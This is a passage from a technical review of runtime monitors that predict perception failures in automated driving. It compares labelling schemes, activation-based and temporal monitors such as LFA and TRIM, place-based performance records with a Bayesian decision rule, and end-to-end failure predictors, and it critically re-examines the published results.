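so abstaining is worthwhile only when *p* is below one third. A vehicle near pedestrians would need a far heavier penalty for being wrong.

### What one missed pedestrian does to the label

Suppose a frame contains 20 cars and one pedestrian. The detector finds every car, makes no false detections and misses the pedestrian. Average precision is 1 for cars and 0 for pedestrians, so

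mAP = (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

With λ = 0.5, the monitor's training data would label this frame a success, because its mAP is not below the threshold. One confident false detection of a car could lower the mAP below 0.5 and change the label to failure, although the pedestrian's situation would be the same. If the designers had treated all road users as one class, the mAP would be 20/21, or about 0.95.

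The table compares this frame with three others. The last column gives the label that marks a frame as an error whenever the detector misses any object.

| Frame | AP for cars | AP for pedestrians | mAP | Missed-object label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 cars found, the only pedestrian missed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Error |
| All 20 cars found, one of five pedestrians missed | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Error |
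| 19 of 20 cars found, the only pedestrian found | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | Error |
| Everything found, but a phantom pedestrian has a higher score than the real one | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | No error |

Missing a pedestrian lowers mAP by half a point when that person is alone and by a tenth of a point when four others are nearby, but the danger to the person is the same. No choice of the threshold λ solves the problem, because any value high enough to flag the second frame, in which the detector missed a pedestrian, also flags the fourth, in which it missed nobody.

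This is why Keser and Knoll and other recent researchers use missed-object labels. In the TRIM paper, Yatbaz and colleagues add that estimating an aggregate metric doesn't directly answer the yes-or-no question of whether to raise an alarm. That objection applies to monitors that estimate mAP. It applies less to the 2020 monitor, which already gave a yes-or-no answer, although its labels still came from mAP.

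The newer label has its own drawbacks because it ignores phantom objects, which mAP counts, and treats every missed object as equally serious. Designers can prioritise the most dangerous misses by restricting which objects count. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, criticised earlier monitors for weighting errors equally and used spatial filtering to focus on the regions that matter most for safety. In their survey, Yatbaz and colleagues noted that the field lacked performance metrics designed for safety. The freedom to choose the target is the approach's main strength but also a risk, because a monitor trained on a poor target can score well in tests and still miss the failures that hurt people.

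### Layer Feature Attention

Most activation monitors for camera detectors use one layer, usually the last. Keser and Knoll's Layer Feature Attention (LFA) uses four and learns how much weight to give each. Early backbone layers respond to fine detail such as edges, and later ones to larger structures and object types, so different kinds of failure might be detectable at different depths.

The researchers take a detector pretrained on general photographs, train it further on driving images, and freeze it. They then label each frame in a separate set of images by whether the detector missed any object. They train the monitor on these labels, giving extra weight to the rarer outcome, and test it on images that neither network has seen.

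For each frame, LFA averages every channel in the four layers, which have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. Because the resulting lists *f* differ in length, a learned matrix *W* and offset *b* convert each one into a vector of a common length:

z_ℓ = LayerNorm(W_ℓ f_ℓ + b_ℓ), for ℓ = 1, 2, 3, 4.

LayerNorm rescales the vector so that no layer dominates merely because its numbers are larger. LFA adds a fifth vector, the summary, whose starting values are also learned, and passes all five through one block of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In this block, the summary collects information from the layers. The network computes a query vector *q* from the summary and a key vector *k* from each of the five vectors, including the summary. The weight on each is

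α_ℓ = softmax(q · k_ℓ / √d),

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The better a layer's key matches the query, the more that layer contributes. A small final network reads the updated summary and classifies the frame as "error" or "no error". Since *q* and *k* depend on the activations, the weights can differ from frame to frame.

Keser and Knoll tested LFA with two detectors on KITTI and on BDD100K, the full 100,000-image version of the BDD dataset. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them, while DETR uses a transformer to predict all boxes at once. They compared LFA with three other trained monitors. One used only the detector's confidence scores, and the other two used the last layer, either in full or after suppressing the weaker activations. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the share of error frames that the monitor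 missed at its chosen threshold.

| Dataset and detector | Confidence scores | Last layer | Last layer, weak activations suppressed | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 (18%) | 0.891 (6%) | 0.887 (6%) | 0.912 (21%) |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 (31%) | 0.793 (20%) | 0.772 (46%) | 0.842 (20%) |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 (42%) | 0.774 (33%) | 0.770 (39%) | 0.805 (13%) |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 (17%) | 0.697 (4%) | 0.699 (7%) | 0.716 (3%) |

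LFA has the highest AUROC in all four rows. Its clearest success is on BDD100K with DETR, where it missed 13% of the error frames and the next best monitor missed 33%.

The BDD100K results also fit poorly with the idea that activations are the better source of information. With both detectors, the monitor that used only confidence scores had a higher AUROC than either of the last-layer monitors. LFA beat it with DETR, but by less than 0.01. Unlike a plain confidence threshold, the confidence-only monitor also learned from labelled failures. Some of the benefit of performance-based introspection may therefore come from training on real errors, regardless of the monitor's input.

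On KITTI with DETR, LFA ranked frames best but missed more errors than the last-layer monitors. Keser and Knoll attribute this to a shortage of error frames, because the detector makes few mistakes on KITTI, but their own figures imply that most test frames are errors. The unmodified last-layer monitor had a recall of 0.94 and an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.952, which implies a precision of 96%. A monitor with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* has an AUROC of at least *r*(1 − *f*), so the last-layer monitor's AUROC of 0.891 requires a false-alarm rate of at least 5%. At that rate, precision can reach 96% only if roughly 60% or more of the test frames are errors.

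The choice of threshold is a simpler explanation. LFA's recall and F1 score imply a precision of 98%, so it was set to flag errors more cautiously than the others and would have caught more at a lower threshold. Designers who care most about missed failures would need to compare the monitors at the same false-alarm rate, which the published results don't allow.

The researchers also tested whether the attention mechanism matters, using KITTI and Faster R-CNN. A version that gives all four layers equal weight had an AUROC of 0.820, and one that simply joins the features had 0.821. Both beat the last-layer monitor's 0.793, and attention raised the score further to 0.842. More than half of the improvement therefore came from reading additional layers. Attention also cut the share of missed error frames from about 28% to 20%, but the F1 score hardly changed, so the full version had higher recall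 but lower precision.

### Which layers carry the signal

The learned weights show which layers LFA relies on. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, the second layer received a weight of 0.50, and the third and fourth shared most of the rest. On BDD100K, the third layer received 0.67. Keser and Knoll suggest that later layers are more dependable on BDD100K because its weather and lighting vary more, which affects fine detail most. The first layer received almost no weight on either dataset, which is surprising because LFA was partly motivated by the idea that early layers contain the detail needed to find small or partly hidden objects. Averaging each channel over the whole frame may explain this, because a small object barely changes the average.

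Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern in LiDAR detectors. Their paper, *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, compared activations from different depths of PointPillars and CenterPoint on KITTI and nuScenes. Earlier layers made errors easier to detect but required more computation, and the paper proposed a monitor that combines several layers. A distant pedestrian may appear as only a handful of points in a LiDAR scan. Early layers have a finer grid, so they are less likely to merge these points with their surroundings.

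The same group presented a later monitor in *Multi-Layer Self-Assessment with Filtering for 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* in December 2025. According to the TRIM paper, this monitor filters objects to focus on misses that matter for safety, and it labels a frame as an error when a true object has no matching prediction. The LiDAR work, like the camera work, has moved towards several layers and missed-object labels, and the results from both give designers little reason to read only the last layer by default. The 2025 monitor still processes each frame separately, a limitation TRIM addresses by processing short sequences of frames.

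### Locating the missed object

An alarm about a whole frame doesn't show where the missed object is. Yang and colleagues trained a network to draw boxes around the objects a detector has missed. The network uses only the camera image, so it can work with a detector whose internal workings are secret, as long as engineers can run that detector on labelled images to collect its mistakes.

A learned predictor was chosen because simple rules about difficult objects leave many misses unexplained. Such rules could cover objects that are heavily hidden, cut off by the edge of the image, at least 50 metres away or no more than 25 pixels tall. For two detectors, more than 28% of the missed objects had none of these properties.

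Their network produces three maps of the image. The first marks a region that should contain all the missed objects, and during training the other two maps are restricted to this region. The restriction helps because missed objects cover only about 2% of the pixels, so a network trained on the whole image could do well by predicting no missed objects at all. The second map gives the probability that each point is the centre of a missed object, and the third gives the object's height and width. The network draws a box wherever the centre probability exceeds 0.5, and a final step removes overlapping duplicates.

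The experiments covered only cars. The detector, SSD, was trained on general photographs and then applied to KITTI, where it missed 13,265 cars in 5,184 images. On the test portion, the network found 1,703 of the 1,933 missed cars, a recall of 88.10%. It also drew 375 wrong boxes, so its precision was 81.95%.

However, the test favoured the predictor in two ways. Every image contained at least one missed car, so the results don't show how often the predictor would raise a false alarm when the detector had found every car. The detector was also poorly prepared for KITTI and found only about 35% of the cars in the test images. The predictor had trained on KITTI, so it acted largely as a second car detector that was better suited to the data. Adding its boxes to the detector's raised the F1 score by 40 percentage points on the KITTI test set. The gains were 8.2 points on nuScenes and 4.8 points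 on a set of video-game scenes, neither of which the predictor had trained on.

A fairer test would use a detector trained on the same roads, since its remaining misses would probably be harder to predict. Engineers with thousands of labelled KITTI images could also retrain the detector on them, but Yang and colleagues didn't compare their predictor with that alternative.

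## The case for past experience

A system with a performance record from earlier drives can warn of a difficult spot before the vehicle sets off, while a monitor that relies on the current frame can't raise an alarm until the vehicle gets there. Past-experience introspection can also use an activation memory, which stores the network's internal patterns at each place instead of its results.

### Why places are worth remembering

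Automated vehicles seldom drive anywhere new. In *Compressed Map Priors for 3D Perception*, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2026) point out that operators typically confine current vehicles to a mapped area, and that larger fleets will cover the same streets repeatedly.

Perception errors also recur in the same places. Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) found in *Learn from experience* that past mistakes at a location were a good indication of future ones, as long as the place looked similar. One bicycle rack always produced false pedestrian detections. Images were too dark when the vehicle entered a tunnel and too bright when it left. A record of past errors can capture such failures even if nobody knows what causes them.

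Advance warning matters most when a person has to take over. Gurău and colleagues cite research showing that a driver can need up to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the vehicle. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels about 210 metres in 15 seconds and 560 metres in 40. A monitor that checks the current frame assesses perception where the vehicle is now, which is too late for such a long handover. With a record of past perception performance, a fleet operator could avoid a street where perception has been poor or schedule a driver for it.

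A record can also include missed pedestrians, provided another sensor or a person identifies them afterwards. Designers can build it without access to the detector's internals, such as its activations. But the record describes only one detector's errors, so engineers who replace that detector have to rebuild the record, either from saved recordings or by driving the routes again.

Robots can use the same kind of knowledge to choose a route. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), a robot learned from its failures in new environments and planned routes to avoid repeating them. It had over 80% fewer navigation failures than with competence-aware planners that didn't use introspective perception. This suggests that a log of past failures works best when combined with monitoring of current sensor data.

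### From counts to a decision

At each location, Gurău and colleagues count every correctly detected pedestrian as a success, and every missed or phantom pedestrian as a failure. Let θ be the unknown probability of success there. If the observations are independent given θ, the probability of a particular sequence with *k* successes in *n* observations is

P(X | θ) = θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k).

Before the first visit, the record is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1). Setting α and β to 1 makes every success rate equally likely. Bayes' theorem multiplies this density by the probability of the observations:

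θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) × θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) = θ^(α+k−1) (1 − θ)^(β+n−k−1).

The result is another beta distribution, with parameters α + *k* and β + *n* − *k*. To update the record, the software only has to add the number of successes to α and the number of failures to β.

Suppose the detector has succeeded in 5 of 8 observations at a crossing. The record becomes Beta(6, 4), which has a mean of 0.6. Designers choose a success rate τ below which they consider perception to be failing. The probability that it is failing is then

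P(failing) = P(θ ≤ τ) = ∫₀^τ Beta(θ; 6, 4) dθ,

which is 0.48 for τ = 0.6.

The vehicle can either offer to drive autonomously or deny autonomy and ask a person to drive. If wrongly offering autonomy costs L_offer and wrongly denying it costs L_deny, the expected losses are

loss from offering = P(failing) × L_offer,
loss from denying = (1 − P(failing)) × L_deny.

When a wrong offer and a wrong denial each have a loss of 1, offering has an expected loss of 0.48 and denying 0.52, so the vehicle offers autonomy. When the loss from a wrong offer is three times as large, the expected loss from offering rises to about 1.4, and the vehicle denies autonomy. In general, it offers autonomy when P(failing) is below L_deny / (L_offer + L_deny), which is 0.5 when the losses are equal and 0.25 when L_offer is three times L_deny.

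The amount of evidence matters as well as the success rate. With 50 successes in 80 observations, P(failing) falls to about 0.33, and the vehicle still denies autonomy at the threefold cost. With 500 in 800, it falls to about 0.08, and the vehicle offers autonomy. Two successes and no failures would also be enough, because P(failing) is then 0.6³, or about 0.22, but that is very little evidence when pedestrians are at risk. Designers can require more evidence by raising τ. At τ = 0.9, the vehicle would need 13 successes in a row.

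The independence assumption is doubtful because successive frames can show the same pedestrian. Ten such frames would count as ten successes, although the detector has passed only one test. Under the definition of success, correctly reporting an empty street also adds no observation, so a quiet road could keep its starting distribution after many faultless drives. At τ = 0.6, that distribution gives a P(failing) of 0.6, so the vehicle would deny autonomy there just as it would at a place it had never visited.

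### The Milton Keynes experiment

Gurău and colleagues tested performance records on 60 km of driving in Milton Keynes, England. They drove the same route eight times over six months in varying conditions and recorded about 70,000 images. They tested on each drive in turn, using a record built from the others. Later drives therefore helped to predict performance on earlier ones, which couldn't happen in real use.

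The two pedestrian detectors were a support vector machine (SVM) that used hand-designed colour and gradient features and a neural network called MS-CNN. Labelling so many images by hand was impractical, so detections from a laser scanner stood in for ground truth. Poor lighting often causes problems for cameras but doesn't affect a laser in the same way. Once the record is built, the vehicle can use it without the laser.

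On a sample with 3,627 hand-labelled pedestrians, the SVM's scores when checked against the laser data correlated strongly with its scores when checked against the human labels. But the laser missed some people. The researchers suspect this is why MS-CNN, the more advanced detector, appeared to make mistakes in more frames than the SVM. If they are right, some correct detections went into the record as failures.

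The researchers compared two ways of looking up past observations. Lookup by location uses every observation from within a set distance of the vehicle's GPS position. Lookup by location and appearance uses a camera-based navigation system that stores many views of each place, and it selects the nearby images that best match the current one. At night, it would tend to select observations made at night. This method assumes that two images similar enough for the vehicle to locate itself will probably lead to similar detections.

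A wrong offer meant offering autonomy on a frame where the detector made at least one mistake, and a wrong denial meant denying it on a frame without mistakes. When the vehicle offered autonomy on about half the route, lookup by location alone led to wrong offers on 18.4% of all frames and wrong denials on 19.1%. With appearance added, the figures were 15.9% and 17.3%.

These results first appeared in *Fit for Purpose?*, an earlier version of the study by Gurău, Tong and Posner that used only an SVM detector. Its other figures imply that the detector made a mistake in about 52% of frames. Offering autonomy at random on half the route would therefore have produced wrong offers on about 26% of frames. Lookup by location had a recall of about 64% at a false-alarm rate of 39%, and adding appearance improved these to 69% and 36%. The record contained useful information, but about a third of the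 offers were wrong even with the better lookup.

The 2017 results depend considerably on which detector is used. The table shows them for both detectors, with τ = 0.6 and equal costs. The last column gives wrong offers as a fraction of all offers.

| Detector and lookup | Frames with autonomy offered | Frames with a wrong offer | Share of offers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, location | 6.6% | 1.4% | 21% |
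| SVM, location and appearance | 41.3% | 12.4% | 30% |
| MS-CNN, location | 16.6% | 6.9% | 41% |
| MS-CNN, location and appearance | 32.7% | 14.1% | 43% |

The same figures imply that the SVM made a mistake in about 43% of frames and MS-CNN in about 51%. With MS-CNN, using the record was therefore only slightly better than offering autonomy at random. This result is a serious weakness in the evidence, because MS-CNN is much closer than the SVM to the detectors in use today. A stronger detector's errors may depend less on place, or the laser's misses may have made the record less accurate.

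For MS-CNN with appearance lookup, tripling the penalty for wrong offers of autonomy reduced them from 14.1% of frames to 7.4%. Nearly all of this improvement came from offering autonomy less often, on 18.2% of frames instead of 32.7%, rather than from choosing better places to offer it. Of the remaining offers, 41% were still wrong.

The study compared the records only with always offering autonomy and always denying it. Gurău and colleagues explain that a fair comparison with confidence scores would have required changes to both methods, since a record applies to a whole frame and a confidence score to a single detection. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether records work better than the confidence scores the detector already produces.

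The decisions were also unstable. With MS-CNN and τ = 0.7, the decision changed every metre on average, or about eight times per second at 30 km/h. The longest stretch of correct predictions was 55 metres, but a 15-second handover needs 210 metres. Combining observations over a few hundred metres of road could make the decisions steadier, but a single troublesome bicycle rack would then have little effect on them.

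A vehicle can look up records of past experience by location without a camera image, so it can check a whole route in advance. Lookup by appearance is more accurate but needs the current image, so the vehicle loses the early warning that makes these records attractive. A vehicle could use location to plan the route and appearance to check each place on arrival.

### Remembering activations instead of places

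An activation memory doesn't need a map, and it can recognise a familiar kind of scene on an unfamiliar street. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built one by recording which neurons were active. In a layer near the output, each neuron with a value *v* contributes one bit:

bit = 1 if v > 0, otherwise 0.

After training, they run the training images through the network again. For each class, they store the patterns from the images that the network classified correctly. On the road, the monitor compares the current pattern with those stored for the predicted class. It counts the bits that differ, a number called the Hamming distance, and raises an alarm if every stored pattern differs by more than a chosen limit. For example, 1001 and 1011 have a Hamming distance of 1, so with a limit of 1, the monitor would accept 1011 if 1001 were stored.

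The limit controls the balance between missed errors and false alarms. With a limit of 0, the monitor raised an alarm for 7.66% of handwritten digit images, and 10.7% of those alarms were for misclassified digits. It therefore caught about 69% of the network's errors. With a limit of 2, it raised an alarm for only 0.6% of images, and 31.7% of those alarms were correct, but it caught only about 16% of the errors.

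Cheng and colleagues also tested a monitor for stop signs. With a limit of 3, it raised an alarm for 4.58% of images, and 54.5% of those alarms were justified. The second figure may rest on very few alarms, since the published percentages are consistent with just 11 alarms on 240 images, 6 of them justified. They also applied the method to a network that picks out the vehicle directly ahead on a highway, but reported no error rates for it.

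On/off patterns discard a lot of information, because a barely active neuron counts the same as a very active one. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits per neuron to record which interval its value falls in. In *Outside the Box* (2019), Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling store the range of values instead. For each class, they group the activations from correctly classified training images into clusters and draw the smallest box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a prediction only if the current activations lie inside one of the boxes for the predicted class.

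In their two-neuron example, the values for one class run from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. The monitor would accept activations of 0.02 and 0.35 but reject 0.02 and 0.60. Designers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms, but the monitor may then accept more unfamiliar inputs. Boxes also include combinations of values that never occurred in training, since each side covers the full range for one neuron.

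Henzinger and colleagues tested the method by leaving some classes out of training and checking whether the monitor rejected images of those classes. A softmax threshold performed poorly when the network had learned only a few classes, because the network often assigned high confidence to unfamiliar images. This supports using activations to detect new kinds of object, which is a different task from detecting missed pedestrians.

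A nearest-neighbour memory keeps the individual cases instead of drawing a boundary around them. If *f* is the list of activations for the current frame and f₁ to f_k are the *k* most similar lists in memory, the monitor can use their average distance as its score:

score = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖f − fᵢ‖.

A high score means that the memory contains nothing similar. The lookup in the TRIM experiments is this kind of monitor, and its memory holds only error-free LiDAR frames. It would therefore give a low score to a frame that resembles past successes, even if the perception system missed a cyclist in it.

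Researchers have also applied activation memories to object detectors. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, Wu and colleagues used boxes with Faster R-CNN in 2024 and got strong results for unfamiliar objects on KITTI and BDD100K. The monitor checks activations from the fully connected layers, which process one proposed region of the image at a time. If the detector never proposes the region containing a pedestrian, the monitor has no activations from that region to check.

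In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) measured how well unfamiliar activations predict errors in LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images. They counted a frame as a failure if the predicted lanes were on average more than 0.5 metres from the true ones. The memory they built summarised the training activations as overlapping clusters and gave a high score to frames that fitted none of them well.

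This score had an AUROC between 0.636 and 0.729, depending on the activations used. A network trained on labelled failures reached 0.780 with activations, and one that used only LaneSegNet's outputs reached 0.825. Unfamiliarity is therefore a sign of error, but an incomplete one. The test may have favoured the outputs, though, because Advani and colleagues excluded frames in which no predicted lane matched a true one. Those include the frames in which LaneSegNet missed every lane, where its outputs might have been least informative.

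### Retraining on past mistakes

A vehicle can also use its past mistakes to improve its detector. *Wrong Today, Right Tomorrow* (Hawke, Gurău and colleagues, 2015) calls this experience-based classification. After the detector finds possible pedestrians, a filter compares them with a stored 3D model of the street and rejects any that don't touch the ground or are an implausible size. The system saves these and, at the end of the drive, retrains the detector with them as examples of background, without anyone having to label the images.

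The researchers tried this with about 40 km of driving in Oxford and tested the results on a North Oxford route in January. Retraining on earlier January drives along the same route improved the detector most. Drives along that route in May also helped, but August drives in central Oxford did not. When they trained one detector on all the drives in sequence, it improved with the January data and then got worse as they added May and August, so past experience can make a detector worse when conditions differ.

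The filter can only reject detections that the detector has made, so this method learns from phantom pedestrians but not from real pedestrians the detector missed. It also doesn't raise an alarm when the retrained detector fails. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless classify it as a monitoring method based on past experience, alongside performance records.

Hawke, Bewley and Posner (2017), in *What Makes a Place?*, trained a separate pedestrian detector for each point on a route. They drove a 1 km loop twice in a row and used detectors trained on one lap to find pedestrians on the other. Detectors trained on 10 or 100 neighbouring frames had an average precision of 0.689, but with 1,000 frames this fell to 0.450. The same type of detector trained on general photographs scored 0.483, and MS-CNN, trained on another city's streets, scored 0.588.

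The researchers explain that their simple classifier could learn to separate pedestrians from a few backgrounds but not from many. Larger neural networks can learn many more backgrounds, so they probably have less to gain. The two laps also took place under almost identical conditions, and the researchers describe the result as an upper limit for this type of detector.

### Memory inside the driving system

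In most recent research on remembering places, the detector or the planning software uses the memory. Zhou and Krähenbühl train a detector together with a compact store of features for each location. When the vehicle returns to a location, the detector combines the stored features with its current camera images. On nuScenes, this raised the mAP of three detectors by 1.0 to 3.7 percentage points. During training, they hide random patches of the memory so that the detector also learns to work without it.

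Memory can also compensate for a failing sensor. In an example from *PriorEye* (2026), mud covers much of the vehicle's cameras, and stored images of the street help the planner keep the vehicle in its lane. *Driving on Memory* (2026) notes that a memory tied to location can include things a detailed map leaves out, such as how crowded a place usually is. Networks may remember places even without a separate memory store. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) found that driving models using sensor data scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on the same scenes when their training data left out those locations.

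In these studies, memory helps the vehicle perceive or plan, but the vehicle doesn't use it to detect when perception is failing. Designers could add a performance record to a store like Zhou and Krähenbühl's with little extra space, because the record needs only two numbers for each place.

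## Which approach catches more failures in direct comparison

Researchers rarely test confidence scores, performance predictors and records of past performance on the same data, and the published results often measure different things. A confidence score applies to one bounding box, a performance predictor usually to a frame, and a record of past performance to a place. Studies of end-to-end driving, where one trained model turns sensor data into a planned path or steering command, often count crashes or off-road episodes.

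A monitor's recall can change depending on whether failures are counted by frame or by episode. Suppose a detector misses the same cyclist in six successive frames, and the monitor flags only the last two. The monitor's recall is 33% by frame and 100% by episode.

The studies also label errors differently. Gurău and colleagues counted phantom pedestrians as mistakes, but the TRIM experiments did not. A bicycle rack that always triggers a false pedestrian detection would therefore make a place unreliable only under the first rule.

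### Why a detector's score is an awkward rival to a place record

Gurău and colleagues considered comparing their performance records with the detector's own confidence scores, but gave two reasons why the comparison would be unfair. One is that the two methods need different sets of bounding boxes. Their MS-CNN detector reported only boxes scoring at least 0.8, so a monitor using those scores would receive mostly confident detections and offer autonomy too often. Lowering the cut-off would give the monitor doubtful boxes as well, but it would also fill the performance record with false detections, and the method based on that record would then deny autonomy too often.

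The other reason is that the detection threshold and the decision threshold are coupled. Suppose the vehicle denies autonomy whenever a reported box scores below a decision threshold. With a detection threshold of 0.8, a decision threshold of 0.7 has no effect. A decision threshold of 0.9 makes the vehicle deny autonomy when a box scores between 0.8 and 0.9, but raising the detection threshold to 0.9 would remove those same boxes. Designers therefore can't study the decision separately from the detector. With a place record, they can keep the detector fixed and vary only τ, the success rate they require.

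This argument rules out the simplest comparison, but researchers could run a fairer one. They could fix the detection threshold, label each frame using only the reported boxes, and build the record from those boxes. The confidence monitor could also use the discarded candidates. If each method then gave one risk score per frame, researchers could use AUROC to compare the methods across all decision thresholds.

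### Three kinds of monitor on the same LiDAR frames

The TRIM experiments make this kind of frame-by-frame comparison, though without a place record. Yatbaz and colleagues monitored CenterPoint, a LiDAR-based object detector, on nuScenes without changing its weights. They trained their monitor on 560 scenes, in which 3,040 of 22,507 frames contained a missed object. They chose its settings on another 140 scenes and tested it on a further 150.

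TRIM is based on the idea that failures often develop gradually, for example as a parked van hides more and more of a cyclist. The monitor takes channel statistics from the current frame and the three before it, which together span 1.5 seconds. A first layer compresses each frame's statistics to 128 numbers. A temporal convolutional network, which applies learned weights to neighbouring frames, then estimates the probability that the detector has missed an object in the current frame. TRIM uses no later frames, so it could run on a moving vehicle.

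The table compares TRIM with simpler monitors. The best version uses two of the three points in the detector, which reduces the input from 3,200 numbers per frame to 1,920. The last two columns are calculated from the published false-alarm rates at 95% recall.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | 0.436 | 4,880 | 15.2% |
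| Lookup, one frame, 3,200 numbers | 0.617 | 4,460 | 16.4% |
| Trained network, one frame, 3,200 numbers | 0.679 | 4,210 | 17.1% |
| Trained network, one frame, 1,920 numbers | 0.686 | 4,170 | 17.3% |
| Trained network, four frames, 1,920 numbers each | 0.704 | 3,870 | 18.4% |

The test set has 6,019 frames, of which 918 contain an error. At 95% recall, the best monitor catches about 872 of them. Its false-alarm rate is 0.759, so it also flags about 3,870 of the 5,101 frames without an error. About 18% of its alarms are therefore correct, compared with 15% if frames were flagged at random.

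The absence of an alarm is more informative, because about 46 of the monitor's roughly 1,275 unflagged frames (3.6%) contain an error. But a vehicle that relied on its detector only in unflagged frames could use it for just 21% of the test.

### What the TRIM scores say about each approach

The confidence monitor in this test used only the highest score in the frame and treated a low value as a warning. Its AUROC was below 0.5 because error frames tended to have higher maximum scores. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that error frames contain more objects, which gives the detector more chances to produce one very high score. Treating a high value as the warning instead would give an AUROC of 0.564, still below the lookup's.

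The maximum confidence score is a weak signal of failure, because a score of 0.95 for a nearby car doesn't show whether the detector missed a hidden cyclist. Averaging the maximum over four frames didn't help. A monitor can make much better use of the scores if it learns from labelled failures. Keser and Knoll's confidence-only monitor did this and beat both last-layer monitors on BDD100K. The TRIM result is therefore strong evidence against using maximum confidence, but only weak evidence against confidence-based introspection in general.

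Yatbaz and colleagues present the lookup as a baseline, though it counts as past experience under their survey's definition. The fairest comparison is with the trained network that uses the same 3,200 numbers from one frame. The network scores 0.679 and the lookup 0.617. However, the network learned from frames with and without errors, while the lookup stored only error-free frames. A lookup that stored both kinds and checked which kind the current frame resembled more would be a stronger baseline.

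Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.018, with the same features, training data and settings. This gain is small compared with the variation between scenes. The four-frame monitor scored 0.736 on the scenes used to choose its settings and 0.704 on the test scenes, a difference the researchers think could be due to the choice of scenes. Some of this variation cancels out when two monitors are tested on the same scenes, but the published error margins cover only differences between training runs.

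At the default threshold of 0.5, the four-frame monitor caught fewer errors than the single-frame monitor, with a recall of 66% compared with 74%, but its false-alarm rate was also lower, at 37% compared with 47%. The four-frame monitor performs better when both have the same recall.

TRIM can also predict future errors. When Yatbaz and colleagues trained the version with 3,200 numbers per frame to predict errors half a second ahead, its AUROC was 0.697, about the same as for the current frame. At 2.5 seconds ahead, it fell to 0.668. They note that persistent errors may contribute to this result, since an object missed now is likely to be missed again half a second later.

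### Learning from failures or spotting the unfamiliar

A second comparison of these two strategies uses the lane-mapping network LaneSegNet. For each kind of activation, Advani and colleagues tested an unfamiliarity score against a monitor trained on labelled failures. The trained monitor had the higher AUROC both with features from the network's overhead view of the road (0.773 versus 0.729) and with features from the camera images (0.753 versus 0.679).

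The trained monitor performed better with both kinds of features, as it did in the TRIM experiments, so the advantage of learning from labelled failures isn't limited to missed objects.

### Early comparisons in end-to-end driving

Much of the early work on end-to-end driving used monitors that had seen only normal driving. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, introduced SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns from images of normal driving, so it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar scenes badly. For an image *x* with *N* pixel values and a reconstruction *x′*, the error is

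e = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

SelfOracle fits a statistical distribution to the errors from normal driving and uses it to choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate. In 72 simulations, it predicted 77% of crashes and off-road episodes, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. The error measures how closely a scene resembles earlier driving, so SelfOracle is closer to past experience in the four-family scheme, although the researchers call the error a confidence estimate.

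SelfOracle uses only the image, so it can miss a flaw in the driving network when the scene looks normal. ThirdEye instead uses maps of the pixels that most influence the steering. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) reported that it predicted up to 98% of failures, up to three seconds ahead, and clearly outperformed SelfOracle.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) then tested both against Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. The 265 failures came from simulated drives in bad weather or with deliberately faulty driving networks. The table gives averages over warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

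| Monitor | Recall, all failures | Precision, all failures | Recall, faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 95% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 93% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 57% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 95% |

ThirdEye still caught more failures than SelfOracle, but it raised so many false alarms that its combined score was lower, even though that score gave recall much more weight than precision. Grewal and colleagues adjusted the length of the warning window to each recording's frame rate, whereas the ThirdEye study always used 15 frames.

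The ensembles performed impressively, but none of the rival methods had learned from labelled failures, so the test doesn't compare confidence with performance prediction. The ensembles also consisted of newly trained networks, while the failures came from existing recordings of other networks driving. Disagreement among the ensembles' networks was therefore a useful warning about the scene, but not a measure of the failing network's own uncertainty. The task was also limited to keeping a car on a simulated track.

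### Newer tests with trained rivals

Deep ensembles did less well against a monitor that had learned from failures. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors for planners on nuScenes. A planned path counted as a failure if it came within one metre of another road user, which happened in about 8% of samples. Two versions of the paper's RiskMonitor learned to predict these failures. RiskMonitor-T uses the planner's internal descriptions of its plan and of other road users. RiskMonitor-G also uses the distances between the planned path and the positions the planner predicts for those road users.

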